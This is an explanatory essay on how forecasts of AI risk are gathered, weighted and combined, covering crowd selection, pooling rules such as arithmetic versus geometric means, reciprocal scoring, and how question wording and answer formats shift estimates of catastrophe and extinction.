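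Suppose ten people make independent estimates, each with an error variance of 1. They all read a report with the same error variance, and each moves halfway toward its estimate. Each person becomes more accurate, with an error variance of 0.5. But every forecast now contains half of the report's error, so the errors of any two members have a correlation of 0.5. The average of the ten forecasts has an error variance of 0.275, compared with 0.10 if nobody had read the report. Averaging the ten original estimates with the report as an eleventh would give 0.09.

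Real forecasters' first estimates are not independent, so the loss would be smaller in practice. An organizer can still limit the loss by asking for estimates before handing out reading material, or by asking members which sources they relied on most.

Organizers may also be tempted to recruit people who agree. *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from the Fuqua School of Business, describes an experiment in which participants judged panels of four consultants predicting a company's value. Participants who saw only the consultants' fields preferred a mixed panel, but those who saw only the predictions put more trust in consultants who gave similar answers. A mixed panel on AI will likewise tend to look less reliable than a uniform one, because its members disagree more.

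### Small groups of proven forecasters

If some people are reliably more accurate than others, adding more members eventually dilutes the skill of the best ones. In *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012), Mannes, Soll and Larrick argued for well-chosen groups of three to six experts. In a 2014 analysis using simulations and 90 existing data sets, they found that averaging the estimates of the five most knowledgeable judges was accurate in a wide range of settings.

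Some evidence on group size comes from a survey in which economists have forecast growth, inflation and unemployment since 1968. Researchers ranked the economists by their accuracy over the previous five quarters. According to the Fuqua School of Business, the average forecast of the ten best was more accurate than the average of everyone, and accuracy fell as the researchers added lower-ranked economists. When they added people at random instead, a larger group was always more accurate. Choosing a small group therefore requires a record of each person's past accuracy.

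Goldstein, McAfee and Suri, in *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, tested the idea on a much larger scale with fantasy soccer. Each participant picks a team of real players and each week names one as captain, whose points count double. The researchers ranked 61,635 participants using only their results from earlier seasons, then let groups of different sizes vote for a captain in each of the 38 weeks of the 2012–13 season.

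| Who chose the captain | Points over the season |
|---|---|
| One participant picked at random | 212 |
| One participant picked at random from the top 100 | 277 |
| All 61,635 participants | about 280 |
| The best-ranked participants, in any group of up to 10,000 | over 300 |

The combined vote of the top 10,000 did better than 93% of those voters. Very small groups gave unstable results, since one vote could change the captain. These figures come from a single season, so a few lucky weeks could explain some of the differences.

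Goldstein and colleagues also built a model in which the best person picks the better of two players 80% of the time and each further person is slightly less reliable than the one before, though always better than a coin toss. Majority voting is most accurate in this model with 61 people. With thousands, it is less accurate than the best person alone.

Small groups can also vote more accurately than large ones without any ranking of their members. The Santa Fe Institute reports that Mirta Galesic and colleagues found that five to seven randomly selected people are likely to outperform a larger crowd on choices such as which candidate will win an election. This can happen when most people are wrong on some questions. Suppose each person is right 80% of the time on half of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest. One person gets 60% right overall and a majority of five gets 63%, but a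 majority of 101 gets only about 51%, because it is almost always wrong on the hard questions. Averaged probabilities lose less accuracy than votes in such cases, because a crowd that leans slightly the wrong way forecasts, for example, 45% instead of "no."

The evidence from Metaculus is less favorable to small groups. In 2023 Nikos Bosse recalculated the Community Prediction on past yes-or-no questions using only the 5 to 30 forecasters with the best records, and found that the full crowd did better. Members of the full crowd had chosen to forecast on the site and to answer those questions, so they may already have been a select group. A large crowd also supplies more fresh forecasts, which matter a great deal on Metaculus.

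An organizer starting from a general population should therefore gain a lot by selecting members, while one who already has skilled and active volunteers may gain little. Either way, the group has to be large enough that a few careless answers and absences don't spoil its forecasts.

### Weighting people by their record

An analyst can give weaker forecasters less weight instead of excluding them, but past scores measure skill imperfectly, so the weights contain errors. *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, by Huang, Broomell and Golman, cites work showing that an equally weighted average varies less than one whose weights come from a standard regression on past results. Averaging only the best performers is a compromise, which requires deciding who is good enough but not exactly how good each person is.

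The gains from finer weights are often small. Goldstein and colleagues tried two weighting schemes on the soccer votes and found only slight improvements. Metaculus used to publish a second forecast that gave more weight to users with better records. By 2022 that forecast had averaged a logarithmic score of 0.280 on yes-or-no questions, against 0.261 for the Community Prediction (higher is better). Shortly before questions resolved, the scores were 0.438 and 0.426.

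David Budescu and Eva Chen proposed weighting people by what they add to the group, measured by how much the group's score worsens without them. Someone who is often right when the others are wrong gets far more weight than someone who is fairly accurate but repeats the consensus, who adds almost nothing. In a test with 1,233 people forecasting almost 200 current events, these weights did better than both equal weights and weights based on each person's own accuracy. They also account for shared error, which an ordinary accuracy ranking does not.

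The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for experts who have no forecasting record. The analyst first tests them on "seed" questions from their own field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about one answer below the low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value.

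The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would miss this pattern by at least as much through chance. An expert whose counts are 2, 8, 9 and 1 scores about 0.83, while an overconfident expert whose counts are 5, 5, 5 and 5 scores about 0.00014. Cooke multiplies the calibration score by an information score, which rewards narrow ranges, and gives no weight to anyone whose calibration score falls below a cutoff. Information scores vary much less than calibration scores, so an expert cannot make up for bad calibration by giving narrow ranges.

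Abigail Colson and Cooke compared Cooke's weights, which are based on experts' answers to seed questions, with equal weights in 33 expert studies carried out between 2006 and 2015. Cooke's weights did better in 32 of the studies when they were scored on the same seed questions used to set them. In a fairer test, which set the weights on about 80% of the seed questions and scored them on the rest, they did better in 26. Cooke's method often puts most of the weight on one or two experts, which gives up much of the benefit of averaging.

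An organizer could use this method on near-term AI questions, with benchmark scores, training costs and company revenues as seed questions. A test in 2021 or 2022 would have exposed the many forecasters whose ranges were too narrow to include the scores AI soon reached. It might also have given most of the weight to people who always expect fast progress. For existential risk, these seed questions would test the wrong skill, because forecasting benchmark scores well doesn't show whether someone can judge what a very capable AI would do.

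### How recruitment changes the estimate of AI risk

Samotsvety, a forecasting group founded by Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland, selects its members mainly for accuracy. The three founders finished among the top four on the forecasting platform INFER, ahead of every superforecaster there. In 2022, eleven members estimated several AI risks. For each question, the group dropped the highest and lowest answers and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds.

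The group also published a separate figure for the five people who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before joining. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to help others, and many of its members consider AI one of the greatest dangers to humanity.

| Question | All 11 | The 5 not previously highly engaged | Range of all 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takes over by 2100 | 25% | 14% | 3% to 91.5% |
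| AI causes an existential catastrophe, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4% to 98% |
| AGI arrives within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10% to 70% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45% to 80% |

The smaller group thought AGI was slightly more likely to arrive this century than the whole group did, but its estimate of the chance of a takeover was about half as high. As in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, people disagreed much more about how dangerous advanced AI would be than about whether it will exist.

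The 14% is fragile because it rests on only three forecasts, after the group dropped the highest and lowest of the five. Some of the five forecasters had also become more involved in effective altruism since joining. The comparison can't show whether engagement made people more worried, whether worried people became engaged, or whether engaged people knew the arguments better.

The members' errors were probably correlated in other ways too. The founders had recruited some strong forecasters through social connections, which Lifland said made the group lean further toward effective altruism. Most members had read at least part of Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, and the group discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings. Even a single expert's estimate can be unstable. Carlsmith wrote that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

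The XPT's organizers recruited experts in a way that favored people already concerned about existential risk. They contacted organizations working on the subject, university departments and company laboratories, and they advertised on blogs and Twitter. From hundreds of applicants they chose 80 experts, of whom 32 specialized in AI, 15 in long-run risks generally, 12 in biological threats, 12 in nuclear war and 9 in climate change.

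About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the year before the tournament, 44% of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters had spent more than 200 hours working on causes related to existential risk. Some of this difference comes with expertise in the subject, since few people study human extinction without being worried about it. But it makes it impossible to separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of belonging to a community in the tournament's results.

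Dropout may have made the selection stronger. A reader of the tournament's results put the dropout rate at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, and suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. One participant gave more ordinary reasons for staying, including a sense of commitment and the prize money.

Uneven dropout can move a median even if nobody changes their mind. If 16 experts put a risk at 1% and 16 put it at 5%, the median is 3%. If 11 of the first group and 5 of the second then leave, the median becomes 5%. Statistical margins of error do not account for this. The XPT's 95% interval for the superforecasters' median risk of human extinction had an upper end only about twice its lower end. That interval shows how precisely the survey measured the median of people like those who took part, but not whether they were the right people to ask.

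Samotsvety's 25% and the 3% from the XPT's AI experts are answers to different questions, so they don't show that the two groups' views differ eightfold. Samotsvety's question was about AI taking control against people's wishes, which could leave most of humanity alive. It also assumed that no other catastrophe happened before AI became capable enough to attempt this. The XPT asked about human extinction, without that assumption. The same person could consistently give both answers.

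Samotsvety's 38% also measures something different, because it covers every kind of existential catastrophe from AI, including those caused by human misuse, and assumes that AGI arrives by 2070. The effect of recruitment is therefore clearest from comparing Samotsvety's two figures for the same question, such as 25% with 14% or 38% with 23%.

### Does mixing experts and generalists help?

The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers test experts on a new event with many measurable outcomes. In April 2020, Gabriel Recchia and two colleagues asked 140 British experts, such as epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 members of the public to forecast the pandemic's toll by the end of the year and to give ranges they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. The true figure fell inside the experts' ranges 44% of the time and inside the public's 12% of the time. Knowing the subject helped,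 but both groups greatly underestimated infections and deaths, so combining their forecasts could not have corrected the error.

In the summer of 2020, Thomas McAndrew and two colleagues asked trained forecasters and specialists in vaccines and infectious disease when a COVID-19 vaccine would arrive and how well it would work, then averaged their probability distributions. The average was accurate about when US regulators would approve a vaccine, and it consistently ranked in the better half of the individual forecasts. But both groups underestimated how effective the vaccines would be, so the average did too.

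Different methods can complement each other better than different people do. Bosse and colleagues compared forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland one to four weeks ahead. A crowd of researchers and volunteers beat the combined computer models at forecasting cases, while the models did better on deaths. Deaths follow cases after a fairly regular delay, which a model can use, whereas case numbers depend more on how people behave. The XPT's results also suggest that a panel forecasting AI could include a trend line alongside its human members.

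*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) provides the best evidence on mixed panels for AI. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They counted as superforecasters both top performers in the IARPA tournament and people with highly accurate records on Good Judgment Open.

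For some of the economic measures, participants gave a low, middle and high forecast, which let the researchers separate disagreement between people from each person's own uncertainty. For example, if one person expects growth of 2%, another expects 3%, and both have a standard deviation of one percentage point, the average variance within a person is 1 and the variance between their central forecasts is 0.25, so disagreement accounts for 20% of the total variance. The table applies the same idea to the survey's results.

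| Forecast | Group | Share from each person's uncertainty | Share from disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economic growth, 2030 | Economists | 84% | 16% |
| | AI experts | 85% | 15% |
| | Superforecasters | 89% | 11% |
| Share of adults working or seeking work, 2050 | Economists | 60% | 40% |
| | AI experts | 38% | 62% |
| | Superforecasters | 74% | 26% |

The economists' central forecasts of growth in 2030 had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so the average of 60 economists would vary by less than 0.1 points from one sample to another. A typical economist's own uncertainty was much larger, at about 1.4 points. Recruiting hundreds more economists would measure their average opinion more precisely but would add little information about growth.

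Mixing professions would not have changed that forecast either. The median economist, AI expert and superforecaster all expected annual growth of 2.5%. Pooling the economists with the AI experts gave almost exactly the same spread as either group alone. This agreement could mean the forecast is sound, or that everyone made the same error. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants may have relied too much on past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently.

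Profession mattered more when the researchers asked participants to assume that AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. The median economist then expected growth of 3.5% around 2050, the median superforecaster 4.0% and the median AI expert 5.3%. A panel drawn from only one of these groups would miss much of this disagreement. Mixing professions is therefore most useful for distant and unfamiliar outcomes, where nobody can yet say which group is right.

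Even two samples of the same profession can differ. The median economist in this survey gave the rapid scenario a 10% chance, while the median economist on the LEAP panel gave it 20%. The LEAP panel answered in February and early March 2026, months after some of this survey's respondents, so the gap may reflect recent progress in AI as well as the choice of economists. The two samples' economic forecasts differed much less.

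The survey results also suggest which specialists to add. Among the economists, disagreement about how AI of a given ability would affect growth accounted for 16.1% of the total variance, while disagreement about how fast AI would improve accounted for only 0.3%. Some of the 16.1% may come from people reading the scenarios differently, since each one combined progress in software, science and robotics. Even so, the gap suggests that a panel on AI's economic effects would learn more from people who study how businesses adopt new technology than from additional experts on AI benchmarks.

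## How can risk forecasts be judged and combined when no outcome will settle them in time?

At the end of FRI's 2023 project, the median concerned participant put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI before 2100 at 20%, and the median skeptic put it at 0.12%. With equal weights, the arithmetic mean of the two figures is 10.1%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of 1.7%. On resolved Metaculus questions, switching between these two rules changed the Brier score by less than 0.01. Here it changes the combined forecast about sixfold, and no outcome will show in time which forecast was better.

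Whether a sixfold difference in estimated risk matters depends on the decision. Suppose a catastrophe would kill eight billion people, and a $50 billion safety program would cut the risk by a tenth. The program would cost about $620 per expected death prevented at a risk of 10.1%, $3,700 at 1.7%, and $52,000 at the skeptics' 0.12%, so it looks cheap at all three. A worldwide halt to AI development that cut the risk by the same tenth but cost $50 trillion would come to $620,000, $3.7 million or $52 million per expected death prevented, so the choice of rule for combining forecasts could decide whether the halt looks worthwhile.

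### Rival theories or separate evidence

If one camp is right about AI risk and nobody can tell which, the analyst should use the mean of the two camps' probabilities, as with any two rival experts. Suppose one coin lands heads 20% of the time and another 0.12% of the time, and someone picks one at random and flips it. The chance of heads is 10.06%, and a gambler who bet as if it were 1.7%, the probability given by the geometric mean of the odds, would lose money on average. Expected deaths are proportional to the probability of a catastrophe, so averaging the probabilities also averages the expected deaths under the two theories.

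The geometric mean of odds, which is equivalent to averaging log odds, makes more sense if the two forecasts reflect different amounts of the same evidence. One reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds* tested this idea with a simulation in which evidence about an event arrives over time. Each expert watches until a random moment, then reports a well-calibrated probability. Experts who watch for longer know more and usually give more extreme forecasts. Averaging log odds gives extreme forecasts more influence, and it beat averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings, by a larger margin when the evidence was more volatile.

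The simulation starts at 50%, so an extreme forecast there is a sign of knowledge. The post explains why this can fail. Suppose someone will flip a coin 20 times. One expert treats every sequence as equally likely and so gives any particular sequence about a one-in-a-million chance. Another gives one sequence a 10% chance. The second expert is claiming to know something remarkable, although 10% is much closer to 50%. Skeptics about AI risk see the concerned group roughly this way, as having picked out one strange future from a great many. The concerned group thinks disaster is the likely result of building such machines without first solving a hard problem, so it thinks the skeptics are the ones who need special evidence.

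Another reader objected to the mean with a lottery example. Nine people say that a ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning, and a tenth says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket well worth buying, while the geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 20 million. A third reader replied that the same ten numbers could come from asking whether someone will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine people estimate the chance from the length of the sequence, and the tenth looks it up and finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. Nobody could tell from the forecasts alone that the tenth person is wrong about the lottery and right about the virus.

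### Who dominates each average

Both rules give some people far more influence than others. The table shows panels of ten in which nine people agree and one disagrees. The table's most extreme forecast, 0.000001%, comes from a skeptic in FRI's project.

| Panel of ten | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Nine at 0.12%, one at 20% | 2.1% | 0.20% |
| Nine at 20%, one at 0.12% | 18% | 12.8% |
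| Nine at 20%, one at 0.000001% | 18% | 4.4% |

One worried person raises the mean forecast of a skeptical panel from 0.12% to 2.1%, and one extreme skeptic lowers the geometric mean of a worried panel from 20% to 4.4%. With two forecasters, the geometric mean of 20% and 0.12% is 1.7%. If the lower forecast is 0.000001% instead, the geometric mean falls to 0.005%, more than 300 times lower.

One member of a ten-person panel can never add more than ten percentage points to the arithmetic mean, because no forecast can exceed 100%. The geometric mean of odds has no such limit, so a careless or stubborn member can pull it as low as they like by adding zeros after the decimal point. Few people can say what would justify a forecast of 0.000001% rather than 0.0001%, yet those two extra zeros lower the geometric mean by about the same factor as a change from 50% to 1%.

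### The dispute over *Dissolving AI Risk*

Bates's *Dissolving AI Risk* used this kind of averaging to argue that the risk is much lower than most people who study it believe. The essay was entered in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that offered prizes for arguments that changed its estimates, including its estimate of a 15% chance of catastrophe if AGI is developed.

Bates asked 42 readers of online forums and blogs that discuss AI risk to estimate the probability of each step in an argument modeled on Carlsmith's. A computer then picked one answer to each step at random, usually from different people, multiplied the answers together and repeated the process 5,000 times. Bates took the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why people have seen no sign of alien civilizations.

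The geometric mean of the simulated risks was 1.6%. About half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, while about one in twenty gave 50% or more. Low results are common because a single low answer shrinks the whole product, and even a later answer of 100% can't raise it again. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

Several readers objected to the 1.6%. If each simulation stands for a way the world might be, the chance of catastrophe is the mean across simulations, as in the two-coin example. That mean was about 9.6%, much nearer the Future Fund's own figure. Bates replied that both averages could plausibly be defended and that the spread of the results mattered more than either.

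Other readers objected to mixing answers from different people. Suppose one person gives each of six steps a 20% chance and another gives each step 95%. Their overall forecasts are 0.006% and 74%, with a mean of 37%. If a computer picks each step's answer at random from the two people, the mean overall forecast falls to 3.6%, because most mixtures include several of the low answers. Mixing answers this way assumes that each person's errors on different steps are independent, but general optimism or pessimism about AI probably affects all of a person's answers.

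In the discussion, Bates measured the effect by multiplying each respondent's own answers together and comparing the results.

| How the answers were combined | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers from different people | 9.6% | 1.6% |

Mixing the answers lowered the mean by almost half, while the choice of average made a six- to eightfold difference. Most of the "dissolving" therefore came from that choice, which the survey could not justify.

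Despite these objections, the essay's broader point holds. A 10% average can hide a large chance that the risk is tiny and a small chance that it is very high, and the best policy may differ greatly between those two cases. Bates found that answers about whether people could contain a power-seeking AI were especially good at separating the low-risk simulations from the high-risk ones. But the simulations measure the spread of 42 people's opinions, so the share that came out below 3% is not the probability that the true risk is below 3%.

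### Why publish the groups separately?

A pooled figure also depends on how many people the organizers recruit from each side. With three skeptics for every concerned participant, the mean falls from 10.1% to 5.1% and the geometric mean of odds from 1.7% to 0.45%, even though no individual forecast changes. Readers who see each group's forecast separately can apply their own weights. Someone who gives the concerned group only a 10% chance of being right would estimate the risk at about 2.1%, which is still 17 times the skeptics' figure.

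Publishing forecasts separately also lets people calculate different quantities correctly. Suppose one expert thinks an institution has a 5% chance of collapsing each year and another thinks 0.05%. They expect it to last 20 years and 2,000 years respectively, so someone who trusts them equally should expect 1,010 years. The mean probability gives about 40 years, and the geometric mean of odds gives about 196. The mean probability is still right for the chance of a collapse next year. No single published probability gives the right answer to both questions, so it is safest to calculate the answer under each forecast and then average the results.

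People can make some decisions together without agreeing on a probability. After the XPT, the organizers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity. Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results with FRI, reports that superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters thought AI was less likely than nuclear weapons to kill a tenth of humanity, but they may have thought it was underfunded. When asked to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on these threats, they gave more to nuclear risk than to AI.

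Forecasting groups still publish combined estimates. When Samotsvety estimated the risks of global catastrophes, it used the best available model where one existed and the geometric mean of odds for risks that required more subjective judgment. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) accepts that expert guesses may be the best evidence available but argues that officials need not ask for them only as probabilities.

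Publishing the two groups' forecasts separately leaves readers to decide how to weight them, and a busy official may pick the one that suits a policy already chosen. Some evidence about which group to trust would help.

### Does near-term accuracy identify better judges of risk?

An analyst could give more weight to people who forecast well on questions that have resolved. In the XPT, this would have made little difference. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not differ consistently from the rest in their views on long-term risk.

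Forecasting skill may still help in judging existential risk, despite this result. The 38 questions, which covered bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and AI, measure skill imperfectly. If differences in skill explain only a quarter of the variation in people's scores, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would show up as about 0.15. Chance alone can produce a correlation of that size among 169 people. The data therefore rule out a strong link between accuracy and either optimism or pessimism, but not a modest one.

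Even a clear link between accuracy on short-range questions and skepticism about AI risk might only reflect skeptics' tendency to expect slow change, which is usually right on such questions. Forecasters with excellent records also disagree about the risk. Samotsvety's members were chosen for accuracy, and they are much more worried about AI than most superforecasters.

FRI plans to use the XPT questions that resolve in 2030 to test whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about long-term risk. Those questions cover a longer period than any that have already resolved, but they don't cover the kind of event the two groups disagree about.

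### Rewarding people for predicting one another

Distant questions also weaken motivation, because a forecaster who will never learn the answer has little reason to work hard on the forecast. Tetlock and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose adding scores for how well people predict one another's judgments, including judgments about which questions are informative and which safety measures would help.

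Reciprocal scoring is the best-known way to judge forecasts that no outcome will settle in time. Organizers recruit people with strong forecasting records and split them into two groups that do not communicate. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast, and closer predictions earn bigger prizes. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, one that people choose because they expect others to choose it. If everyone expects the others to aim for the truth, doing the same is the best way to match them.

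In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) explain the incentive with an example in which three forecasters must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious research, and all three win a prize if their answers match. Without further assumptions, they could settle on any of these answers, because once they all agree, nobody gains by being the only one to change. The game could therefore reward all three for saying zero without thinking.

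Now suppose Anna always does the research, and Bob and Charlie know that at least one person in the game does. An answer of zero can no longer win. If the prize is worth the effort and everyone believes that careful researchers will arrive at the same answer, Bob and Charlie will do the research too, and everyone will say 500 million.

A forecaster on AI risk probably can't predict another group's answer just by researching the question carefully. The participants in FRI's 2023 project knew each other's arguments and still disagreed. When that happens, a forecaster also has to guess which camp the other group's members belong to.

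Karger and colleagues also give a mathematical version. A forecaster who reports f receives

−α(f − θ)² − π(f − m)² − cost of effort,

where θ is the truth, m is the average of the others' forecasts, α is how much the forecaster cares about being right, and π is the size of the prize. The best report is

f = (α × own estimate of θ + π × expected value of m) / (α + π).

If the forecaster thinks the others are unbiased, the best guess of m equals the best guess of θ, and the formula gives an honest report. Raising the prize then makes people work harder and improves the forecasts.

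A larger prize encourages more effort, but by the formula it also pulls a forecaster's report closer to what they expect others to say. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk is 20%, expects the others to say 1%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about reporting their own belief. Their best report is then (20 + 3 × 1)/4, or 5.75%.

Karger and colleagues answer this objection by recruiting only people with strong records, whom nobody should expect to be biased. They discuss three other weaknesses:

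- Someone with private information may leave it out because the other group probably lacks it. In a large group this matters less. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%.
- People may be lazy. Organizers can require visible contributions to the discussion and have outside judges grade written reasons.
- Friends in different groups may agree on answers in advance. Organizers can hide who belongs to which group or compare each person with several groups.

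These remedies for laziness and cheating seem practical. The answer to the bias problem is weaker for existential risk, because a group with a strong record on other questions may still be biased on this one.

### Testing reciprocal scoring

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers would soon be known. They asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices, and to give a range for each. One randomly chosen group could win prizes for accuracy, and another could win prizes for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A control group could win the same prizes by lottery. Seventeen superforecasters also answered the questions and competed on accuracy.

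The table gives each group's median error, measured in standard deviations from the control group's average, so lower numbers are better.

| Group | Error of middle estimates | Error of full ranges | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prizes by lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Prizes for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
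| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

People who tried to match the superforecasters gave middle estimates as accurate as those of people who tried to match reality. Their full ranges were slightly worse, but still better than the control group's. The experiment shows that rewarding people for matching superforecasters can produce honest effort. It doesn't show what happens when the superforecasters are wrong, because they were more accurate than anyone else on these questions.

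In a second study, two teams of a dozen forecasters with excellent records predicted US deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021. They made one forecast for the situation as it stood and others for 13 policies or combinations of policies, each starting immediately. Nobody can observe how many people would have died under a policy the government did not adopt, so ordinary scoring could not have worked.

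The phrase "starting immediately" was important. Without it, forecasters might predict a high number of deaths if the government orders people to wear masks, because governments are more likely to issue such orders when many people are dying. Similarly, forecasters asked about the risk from AI if Congress passes a strict safety law might give a misleadingly high answer, because a frightening accident might have persuaded Congress to act.

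### Do people who understand others see less risk?

The XPT used reciprocal scoring for its questions about years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the experts and superforecasters. In both groups, people who predicted others' forecasts more accurately tended to give lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. The table shows the median forecasts of AI risk by 2100 for each group and for the fifth of its members who scored best.

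| | Catastrophe from AI | Extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Best-scoring superforecasters (16 people) | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All domain experts | 12% | 3% |
| Best-scoring domain experts (5 people) | 3% | 0.24% |

If skill at predicting others' forecasts is a sign of good judgment, this favors the skeptics, because the best-scoring experts thought extinction from AI less likely than the typical superforecaster did. But there were only five of these experts, so their median is one person's forecast, and it could have been very different with another person in the middle.

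Superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. Their higher scores may therefore reflect knowing what their friends think rather than knowing more about AI.

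People also tend to assume that others think as they do. A participant who copied their own forecast when predicting what the superforecasters would say would score well if their own estimate was low and badly if it was high. This would link good scores to low estimates even if the low estimates were wrong.

Hadshar reports some evidence that people who predict others' forecasts well are also more accurate on short-range questions. However, accuracy on the XPT's resolved questions was almost unrelated to views about long-term risk. The lower risk estimates of participants with the best reciprocal scores may therefore reflect their familiarity with the group they were predicting. Until this is tested, weighting forecasts by reciprocal score would mostly move the combined estimate toward the view of whichever group the organizers had asked people to predict.

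### Letting a later panel decide

A vote can also substitute for an outcome. LEAP will use one to decide when to count AGI as having arrived. An early LEAP survey asked about slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030, and FRI reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance.

The blogger titotal, following up a complaint by another reader, Yarrow Bouchard, showed that the survey had actually asked panelists to estimate what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the scenario closest to reality. That share of votes can differ greatly from the probability of rapid progress.

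Suppose an expert believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. To forecast whether most panelists would choose "rapid", the expert would also have to account for the panel's mistakes. If the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" when progress is rapid and a 20% chance when it is not, the answer is 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%.

The question about the share of votes needs a different calculation. Suppose the expert thinks that 86% of panelists will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% will if it is not. LEAP scores this question by squared error, so the best answer is the probability-weighted average of the two shares, 0.23 × 86% + 0.77 × 20%, or 35%. If LEAP used absolute error instead, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case.

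The calculation can also be run backward. If the average expert understood the question, used squared error and expected the panel to vote in that way, an answer of 23% would imply a chance of rapid progress of only about 5%. If the expert trusted every panelist to recognize rapid progress, the same answer would imply a 23% chance. Nobody knows which calculation, if any, respondents made. The question was more than three pages long because it described all three scenarios, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it.

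FRI corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger of FRI defended the design, arguing that a panel's vote lets researchers score people who would otherwise never be proved right or wrong. For example, a panelist who will call any future "rapid" can still be asked to predict the other panelists' answers. Karger also noted that the question was only one of several sources for the report's main findings. titotal accepted these points but answered that a single vote question cannot separate a person's view of AI from their view of the panel. Someone who expects half the panel to choose "rapid" may think rapid progress has a 50% chance, or may think that panelists choose at random.

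titotal's solution is to ask both things. Panelists would first give their own probability of each scenario, which nobody can score. They would then predict the panel's most common answer, or the share of the panel that would recognize rapid progress if it happened, which researchers can score in 2030. The direct question shows what people believe, and the others show how well they predict the panel.

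This would not fix every problem. Bouchard also complained that the slow scenario already includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Someone who expects less progress than that still has to choose "slow", so we can't tell from the answers how many people hold that view. The result of a vote in 2030 will also depend on who is still on the panel. A vote can't settle whether a forecast of human extinction was right, because nobody would be left to vote if it happened.

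### How the answer format changes tiny probabilities

All these methods assume that a stated probability reflects a belief. For very unlikely events, the number can depend heavily on the answer format. In a public survey for the XPT, 912 college graduates gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, FRI asked for odds instead and also showed people examples of unlikely events. It saw a millionfold drop, which would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

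The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell which mattered more. People usually see percentages in elections and weather reports, where most values lie between 5% and 95%, and odds in lotteries. Someone who wants to say "possible but very unlikely" might write 1% on one form and 1 in a million on the other. The examples may also have suggested how small an answer should be. In earlier experiments on everyday hazards, answer scales such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000" produced very different estimates, and showing people comparison risks did not remove the difference.

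If a change of format lowered the XPT experts' estimates by only a factor of 100, their 3% chance of extinction from AI would become 0.03%, far below the superforecasters' 0.38%.

An obvious remedy is to average across question formats. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the first of the AI Impacts surveys, averaged the answers to the fixed-probability and fixed-year versions of its timeline questions.

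With extinction estimates, that remedy brings back the original problem. If half of a panel says 2% and the other half, answering in odds, says 1 in 50 million, the mean is 1% and the geometric mean of odds is 0.002%. This 500-fold gap between the two averages would appear even if both halves held the same beliefs.

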